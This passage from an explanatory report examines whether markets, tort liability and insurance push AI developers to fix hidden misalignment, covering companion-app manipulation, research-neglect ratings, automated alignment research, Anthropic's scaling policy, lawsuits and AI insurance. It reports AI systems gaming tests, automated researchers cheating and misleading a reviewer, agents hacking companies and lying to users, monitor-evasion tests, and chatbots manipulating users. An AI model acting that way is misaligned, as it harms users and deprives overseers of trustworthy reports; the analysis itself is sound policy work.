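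### Whose intention counts?

The mix of clumsy tactics also gives reason to doubt that anyone planned them. A company that had tuned its chatbot to hold users would probably not have chosen so many replies that drive them away. Language models learn from fiction and online chat, where needy characters are common, and could pick up this behaviour without instructions. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as evidence that a company's purpose shapes its app, but an outside audit cannot show what the companies told or trained their models to do.

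If the owner did want the chatbot to delay goodbyes, the chatbot is aligned with its owner but not with its user. That still counts as misalignment, but it needs a different remedy from the one for a system that defies its developer. Research that made chatbots follow their owners' wishes more exactly would make a manipulative companion more effective.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, the company wants to benefit its users. It trains its feed on session length as a proxy for that benefit, and the resulting feed lengthens sessions at users' expense. This is misalignment even if only the developer's intention counts, and it resembles the coding agent that passes the tests without repairing the program. The developer cannot see the failure in its own data and would need other evidence, such as surveys of what users value, which Milli and colleagues say platforms rarely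 have.

A company's intention can also change once it learns what its system is doing. OpenAI apparently did not want the extreme flattery it withdrew in April 2025, but it chose to accept some flattery when it restored a version that flattered users less.

The user's own intention is no easier to identify. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what users want on reflection as what they really want, but this is an assumption of their model. Someone who gives more weight to what people actually do could argue that feeds serve them well. Allcott and colleagues put the total cost of overuse to American users at roughly $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to them. But such estimates usually assume that everyone else keeps using the platform, and the TikTok users who wanted $55 to leave while others stayed would have paid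 for everyone to leave together.

What feeds and companion apps show about markets depends on whether misalignment is judged by the developer's intentions alone or by the user's as well. If only the developer's count, many of these products are no longer evidence, including some of the best-documented cases of commerce rewarding bad behaviour. If the user's count too, the products support the claim that markets neglect misalignment, but they weaken the case for spending outside money on technical alignment research. Twitter already offered a chronological feed, and Flourish already let people say goodbye, so the companies knew how to build the alternative but lacked a reason to make it the default. Outside effort would therefore do more good through consumer protection, or through rules that let a whole campus or country change at once.

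## Which alignment work do companies do without outside pressure?

Charities, governments and universities that accept the argument about markets will want to fund the research that companies neglect, so they have to predict what companies will do anyway. Andrew Critch tried this in 2020, a few months before his exchange with Christiano. He rated ten AI research areas from 0 to 10 for how much they might help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and also rated how neglected each had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

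| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | What people want, in a form a machine can act on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
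| Fairness | Keeping a system's decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage during a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
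| Agent foundations | The theory of what an agent is and how it decides | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Critch expected many companies to work on robustness and preference learning because they need both. A company can't roll out a product that breaks when conditions change, and advertisers have always wanted to learn what people like. He expected companies to take up interpretability later, since developers who understand their systems can improve them faster.

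A company has a reason to prevent accidents that a court can blame on it, but the law has more trouble when several companies' systems cause damage together. Critch therefore expected research on these joint side effects to stay neglected. He rated accountability research highly, partly because he hoped researchers who distrusted unexplained products would also start to question the companies behind them. Drug companies need authorisation to develop viruses and must accept outside audits, whereas AI companies in 2020 faced almost no rules about what they built in private.

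Besides filling gaps, outside researchers could strengthen public pressure on companies. If the public wants AI systems to explain their decisions but the technique is ten years away, companies can call the demand unreasonable. They will find that harder once somebody has published a method that works.

### Does alignment work bring deployment forward?

Critch also gave preference learning a low score because he thought progress in alignment generally would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties about them. *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, describes his view that extinction would most likely come from externalities among many competing AI systems and their owners. A system that does exactly what its owner wants could still contribute to such harm.

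GPT-3's history supports part of this worry, because training the model to follow instructions made it easier to sell. But the worry is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if companies would do the work anyway, one more outside researcher hardly changes a release date. An outsider's work makes more difference, good or bad, in areas that companies are slow to enter.

Companies may also stop well short of what society needs in areas they do work on. Critch calculated that each operation has to be 99.99994% safe on average for there to be even a 55% chance that a million operations all avoid some disaster. A product that fails badly once in 10,000 uses might sell well, but it would fail badly about 100 times in a million uses.

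Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for his newsletter, thought he and Critch might agree about how strong companies' incentives were, because his own estimate of a 10% risk from badly motivated AI already assumed strong incentives. But he did not accept that governance was the bigger problem, since he was much more optimistic that existing institutions would cope. Two people can therefore agree on what companies will do and still disagree about what the next researcher should work on. A 10% risk of catastrophe that remains despite strong incentives may deserve more effort than a neglected problem that institutions would handle.

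### What companies published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large preprint archive, for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best. They also forecast whether companies would do more work in each category, based on how much that work helped a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its products more useful.

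| Category | Aim | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | Remains well covered |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | Remains well covered |
| Robustness | Improve the worst performance on unusual inputs | 10 | Remains well covered |
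| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | Remains well covered |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction | 2 | Little growth |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | Little growth |
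| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Little growth |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Some growth |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Critch's forecasts for human preferences and robustness look right so far, and companies also took up interpretability, as he expected. However, Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its own history and values more than incentives that all companies share.

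Critch had expected research on training several systems together to become crowded without paying more attention to society. DeepMind had a team working on games and interacting agents, but the count includes no papers on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had a weaker incentive to study harm from interacting systems because it is hard to tell whose system is to blame. Agent foundations lost its main supporter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that Critch had estimated was responsible for about half of the world's progress. The institute has since moved away from the subject because it doubted the work would produce results in time. The map has no categories for accountability or social choice, so it can't be used to test Critch's forecasts for them.

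Paper counts are a rough guide to effort. Companies may keep robustness work secret to avoid helping attackers, and the count missed some relevant DeepMind papers whose first author worked elsewhere or whose titles lacked the search terms. The count also doesn't measure spending or staffing.

Companies have since worked on several of the thinly covered areas. Anthropic ran the two experiments described earlier, in which researchers gave models hidden objectives or taught them to cheat. Both are research on model organisms, an area Delaney and colleagues had expected to stay unattractive to companies because it can alarm the public and invite regulation, though they allowed that Anthropic might continue. Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. OpenAI worked on controlling untrusted AIs by testing whether GPT-6 Astra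 could evade its monitors.

These examples don't show how the shares have changed, but they do show that an empty category may not still need outsiders two years later. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up control if researchers elsewhere showed it was promising. If outside research did persuade companies to work on control, funding that research was worthwhile even though companies later started doing such work themselves.

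### Can AI do the neglected work?

Automated research could make neglected alignment failures much easier to fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and prompt injection.

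For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model and received a score. They shared their results and built on each other's code. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

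A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and withheld a further test from the AI researchers.

The top-scoring method improved on the original model in the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and received ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap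 and the humans closed 20%.

The comparison is biased towards the automated researchers, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. But automated researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

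Chen and colleagues also tried a model much closer to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for it. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with its full training, scored 72%.

If these results hold up, companies will have little excuse for neglecting a failure that somebody can already measure, and outside researchers will add less by looking for better training fixes. But a company might still reject the safer model if its customers noticed that it followed instructions less well. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check on general abilities because it could not reliably detect a drop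 smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

### What a measurable target leaves out

The study covered only failures that researchers already knew about and could score. Chen and colleagues also excluded tests with fewer than 25 usable cases and tests on which the original model scored below 5% or above 90%. These limits make sense for an experiment, but the failures that matter most to the argument about markets may have no test. An automated researcher working from OpenAI's launch checks in April 2025, for example, would have had no sycophancy score to improve.

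Anthropic had the same problem with its models' break-ins. In its later assessment, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It now tests for the behaviour, including with a hacking exercise that has no solution inside the permitted area. Those tests will be useful, but Anthropic added them only after the break-ins.

Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. A monitor also flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases the AI had simply rerun the same model to get a lucky score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

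Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests and leave much of the search for fixes to AI. Delaney and colleagues wanted governments and charities to support safety evaluations regardless of how much companies spent on them, because a company might design a test that is too easy to pass. Outsiders add independence, so neglect is the wrong measure of whether their support is worthwhile.

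### The pledge to pause

A company can also promise safety work and later decide the promise is too expensive to keep. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for industry-wide action. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the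 pace". This had not yet happened, according to the policy, so Anthropic was responding to competition it expected. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if rivals were racing ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular risk reports, which Williams and Freund thought partly made up for the change. They worried that other companies would use the change as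 an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

Williams and Freund also write that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to delay development in some of these cases, and in November it postponed training as a precaution without saying that the policy required it. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes a list of such goals and relies on the embarrassment of missing them to keep the work going.

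Version 3.0, which Anthropic had revised four more times by July, also uses competition to encourage better safeguards. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay a release. Because the promise depends on cost, outside research that makes a safeguard inexpensive enough for one company to adopt could lead another to adopt it too.

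## Can legal liability make developers pay for hidden failures?

Tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause to others, could give developers a financial reason to prevent failures that their customers never see, including harm to people who are not customers. Voluntary safety goals lack this financial penalty, so a company that misses one faces only some embarrassment.

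In theory, a firm that must pay for harm will spend on prevention up to the amount it saves in expected payments, without being told which repairs to make. If a fault has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, the firm would pay $500,000 a year on average, so any repair that costs less is worth making.

Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a hospital patient is injured. Under *negligence*, the patient has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test that other developers run. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays if its system caused the injury, however careful the developer was. *Product liability* usually depends on whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than it should have been. American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design.

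Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to find out what happened inside the company. But under all three rules, the patient has to know that the AI system caused the injury.

### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million a year. A firm worth $10 billion cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $10 million a year. If victims can trace only one such harm in ten to the firm, that maximum falls to $1 million a year. The firm would then refuse to spend $2 million a year on a precaution worth $100 million a year to everyone else.

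Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay everything a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such firms take on too many risky activities and are too careless in running them. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Shavell also found that negligence works better than strict liability on firms like this, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. Suppose a precaution costs the $10 billion firm $8 million a year and halves the risk. If victims can always trace the harm, the precaution saves the firm only $5 million a year under strict liability, so the firm will not buy it. Under negligence, it saves the full $10 million, so the firm will. But if victims can trace only one harm in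 ten, the saving under negligence falls to $1 million, and the firm will not buy the precaution.

When harm is hard to trace to the firm that caused it, the standard remedy is to increase the damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm only when the firm had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total should then equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable, so a firm that would be held liable one time in ten should pay ten times the harm.

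When only one harm in ten is traced, multiplying damages by ten restores the full incentive only if the firm can pay the larger sum. The $10 billion firm can do that for harms up to $1 billion. For a $100 billion harm it would owe $1 trillion but still pay only $10 billion, so its expected payment stays at $1 million a year.

American law also limits such multipliers. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A total multiplier of ten is just within that limit, because the punitive part is nine times the harm. If victims trace a harm only one time in a hundred, the punitive part would need to be 99 times the harm. Courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Polinsky and Shavell base the multiplier on how likely the firm was to escape liability. A developer that carelessly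 sold a model with a well-hidden fault might therefore face a large multiplier under their theory but no punitive damages in court.

The largest AI developers are not judgment-proof in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's market value at the end of November was more than ten times the $100 billion of harm in the example. But much of that value reflects expected future profit and would shrink after a disaster. Smaller developers have far less to lose.

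Shavell considered other ways to restore the incentive, such as requiring a minimum level of assets, making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and threatening managers with prison. Each has a drawback. A minimum level of assets, for instance, excludes firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. He also considered compulsory insurance, which makes firms more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are.

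### Charging for disasters in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most detailed AI liability proposal. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability because they are dangerous even when done carefully. His summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current American law falls short because victims must prove negligence and punitive damages are too limited.

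Strict liability alone would not be enough. Weil's paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large to compensate for, including human extinction. He proposes charging developers for those risks when a related but smaller accident occurs.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident for the same reason. If the firm could pay only $10 billion in damages, it would not pay for $90 million a year of the expected harm. If a court adds $900 million in punitive damages for each small accident, the firm's expected liability rises to about $101 million a year, which equals the expected harm from both risks.

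This requires a court to estimate the probability of an event that has not happened, and the award is 90 times the ordinary damages. Victims also have to trace the small accident. If they succeed only one time in ten, the punitive award would have to be $9 billion, nearly everything the firm owns. By February 2026 Weil's framework also included insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). However, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how insurers have been excluding AI-related harm from corporate policies.

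### Removing the risk or removing the warning

Weil accepts that if small accidents lead to enormous payments, a developer could prevent those accidents without reducing the larger risk. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

That condition is hard to apply to misalignment. Blocking a coding agent's edits to its tests costs very little but leaves the agent's aim unchanged, while retraining it to care about the task might reduce both risks but cost much more. A court would have to decide which repair was the cheapest, and even the developer may not be able to tell whether the retraining worked.

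Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for hidden failures. A jury is likely to be harder on a company that documented a danger and carried on than on one that never investigated. Strict liability reduces this problem because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, but the problem returns if punitive damages depend on what the company knew.

Cybersecurity offers some evidence that the fear of lawsuits can make it harder for others to learn from a failure. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who investigate data breaches and found that lawyers often run these investigations so that the findings stay confidential, and sometimes tell investigators not to write a report at all. In a later paper, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff draw on the record of cyber insurance to argue that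 holding developers responsible for any harm may not be the most effective way to make AI safer. Hidden breaches and hidden misalignment have much in common, but a developer has more control over its model than a company has over outside attackers.

Supporters of liability disagree about how much it can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that it addresses the central problem directly, because developers impose risks on people who have no say. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which knows its systems best, but this becomes a weakness when nobody yet knows how to look for the fault. A post from the Institute for Law & AI also favours putting liability at the centre, but concedes that liability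 does not solve the shortage of safety research, since a company that pays for a discovery cannot keep all of its benefits.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers, and holds makers strictly liable for defects. A maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it came from an update or from the system's continued learning under the maker's control.

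Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

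But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of personal data files. A firm whose coding agent wrote faulty software cannot claim, and neither could Hugging Face after the attack by OpenAI's agents. The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. A developer could use this defence for misalignment that no existing test detects.

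A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between the developer's fault and what the system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament did not contest the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

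American software companies usually disclaim liability in the contracts that customers accept. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical products in the mid-twentieth century but have mostly left them standing for software. These contracts do not bind strangers whom the software harms.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader rule, SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards and limits fines to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). In Congress, a 2025 bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would treat AI systems as products and let people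 sue over defects, while another from Senator Cynthia Lummis would shield developers from some suits if they published technical information about their models.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Without a new statute, plaintiffs are suing under existing law. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including that the app's design was defective. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. In January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle her case and several others. The lawsuits probably contributed to the new age limit, but regulators were also investigating companion chatbots.

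OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 and published his conversations with ChatGPT. In its defence, OpenAI blamed Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two on behalf of people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

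Another suit that month cites OpenAI's own rules against it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned how she would reduce it, told her not to tell her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published guidelines forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one here. No court has ruled on this. If the argument succeeds, developers will have a reason to set firmer limits, but also to publish less about the ones they have.

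Also in October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company broke consumer protection law by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the complaints also cover AI agents that hacked other companies and lied to users. The states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people and wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

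In each of these cases, someone already knew about the harm and connected it to a particular product. Chatbots make that connection unusually easy because the full conversation is saved with its date, and families could read it. The mild flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied also leaves a record, but people who apologise less to their friends because a chatbot sided with them have no reason to search it, and none has lost enough for a lawyer to take the case.

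### The verdicts on social media design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew that the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff, known as Kaley, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and was 20 at the time of the verdict (KIOS, 2026, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

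| Case | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles (March) | Negligent design that harmed one person | $6 million, of which Meta owes 70% |
| New Mexico, child safety (March and August) | Misleading consumers about safety, then an order to address the harm | $375 million and $567 million |
| Most US states (August) | Settlement over harm to teenagers | At least $17 billion and changes to teenagers' accounts |
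| New Mexico, privacy (October) | Misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech | $25 billion, which Meta will appeal |

Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and later reports put the total at up to $18 billion. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the settlement cost it about a month's sales. According to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, $5 billion of the settlement depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. That condition reduces the advantage a rival would gain by keeping features that Meta has to change.

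The payments were larger when plaintiffs had less need to trace harm to a particular person. Kaley's lawyers had to show that the platforms harmed her, while New Mexico had to show that Meta misled the public. Consumer protection laws usually set a penalty for each violation. A state could use the same approach against a developer that made false claims about its model's honesty or safety tests, even if nobody could identify the users who were harmed. The state would still have to discover that the claims were false. In Meta's case, New Mexico's investigators posed as children on its platforms, and a former employee leaked some of its internal research in 2021.

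Trials can also reveal such evidence. Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract and keep young users. In the next Los Angeles trial, the companies settled before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives from testifying and documents from becoming public. A settlement makes the company pay for a harm that its victims already know about, but other users and researchers learn less than they would from a trial.

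The delay also weakens the incentive. Kaley won about nine years after she joined Instagram. A firm that values next year's money at 90% of this year's would value a dollar paid in nine years at about 39 cents. Managers who expect to leave before then may value it even less.

### Harm that no single victim can prove

Civil courts generally ask whether a product was more likely than not the cause of an injury. Suppose a chatbot raises breakdowns among its users from 10 to 15 a year per 100,000. It caused a third of those 15 breakdowns, so without other evidence no victim can show that it was probably responsible, and the developer pays nothing. If the number rose to 25, the chatbot would have caused 60% of the breakdowns, and all 25 victims might win, including the 10 who would have had a breakdown anyway.

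Chat logs can provide decisive evidence in some individual cases, but they help less when harm builds up over many ordinary conversations. Researchers would first have to show that the harm is more common among the product's users, and most of the data they would need belongs to the developer. Social media plaintiffs could draw on years of outside research, and scientists still disagree about how much harm the platforms did.

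Businesses face the same difficulty in recovering losses. A firm that finds a serious flaw in its software has to show that the coding agent introduced it and that the firm's staff were not at fault for missing it. If the agent passed every test the firm set, the developer will point out that the firm accepted the work. The contract probably also disclaims liability for the loss. The break-ins of 2026 were easier to pursue because the developers admitted that their models were responsible. Transluce did not confidently trace the attempts on the Canadian government website to any company, so there is no obvious defendant.

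## Can insurers put a price on hidden failures?

A company can buy insurance against lawsuits over its AI system, which gives the insurer a reason to look for faults before they cause claims. If the insurer could tell safe systems from dangerous ones, the developer of a dangerous one would pay higher premiums every year, even if no customer had noticed its faults. But insurers can only set a sensible price for losses they can roughly predict.

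### What an insurer needs

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through a fault in an AI system. If the faults are independent, about 100 firms will have a loss in a typical year, and the number will rarely exceed 120. An insurer that charges each firm $12,000 collects $120 million, enough to cover 120 losses.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single fault in it hits all of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it would need enormous reserves to sell the same cover. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by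 one AI provider's error. The article doesn't quote a price for such a risk.

Independence is one of six conditions for insurability in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Losses must also be accidental, the insurer must be able to estimate how likely and how large they are, and the worst case must have a limit. Customers must be willing to pay the premium, and they must not cause losses deliberately or become careless because they have insurance, a problem called *moral hazard*.

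A hidden fault in a popular model makes losses hard to estimate because few of those losses become claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong work. Their lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells cover for AI agents. They calculate that known incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The rate would also fall if failures became harder to notice. Old records also become outdated quickly because agents' abilities are changing so fast.

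A hidden fault in a widely used model also causes losses at many firms at once. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, shows how one company's change can reach all its users at once. Most application developers keep a second provider ready, which helps when a model goes offline but not when it has a hidden fault, because a firm switches models only when it knows something is wrong.

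Insurers can check some of the care a firm takes, such as whether it limits what its agent may do, keeps records and requires a person to approve payments. But a firm that rents a model cannot inspect the model's aims, so the insurer learns little about them by watching the firm. The insurer can test the model itself, usually from the outside, but the model may recognise the test.

### The market in late 2026

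Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times). The premiums for these policies therefore reflect little about the AI systems the policyholders use.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies, another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work. Verisk is considering another for AI agents.

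AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have also asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

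An insurance exclusion leaves the firm to bear the cost of a failure, which reduces moral hazard. But it doesn't reward good systems, because careful and careless firms lose the same cover.

Specialist policies come closer to pricing AI risk. The details below come from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Wall Street Journal report, Armilla AI (2026), Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) and Mixides's *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (2026).

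| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit | What the insurer examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses from model errors, including hallucinations, with options for discrimination and copyright claims | Up to $50 million | How the customer built the model, its data and its past performance |
| Mosaic, with Munich Re | Defined performance failures, for AI developers and vendors | Up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars | Risk assessment through aiSure |
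| Armilla | Model errors, harmful outputs, agent failures, data leaks and damage to other people's property | Up to $25 million per organisation | The model's vulnerabilities and the customer's risk management |

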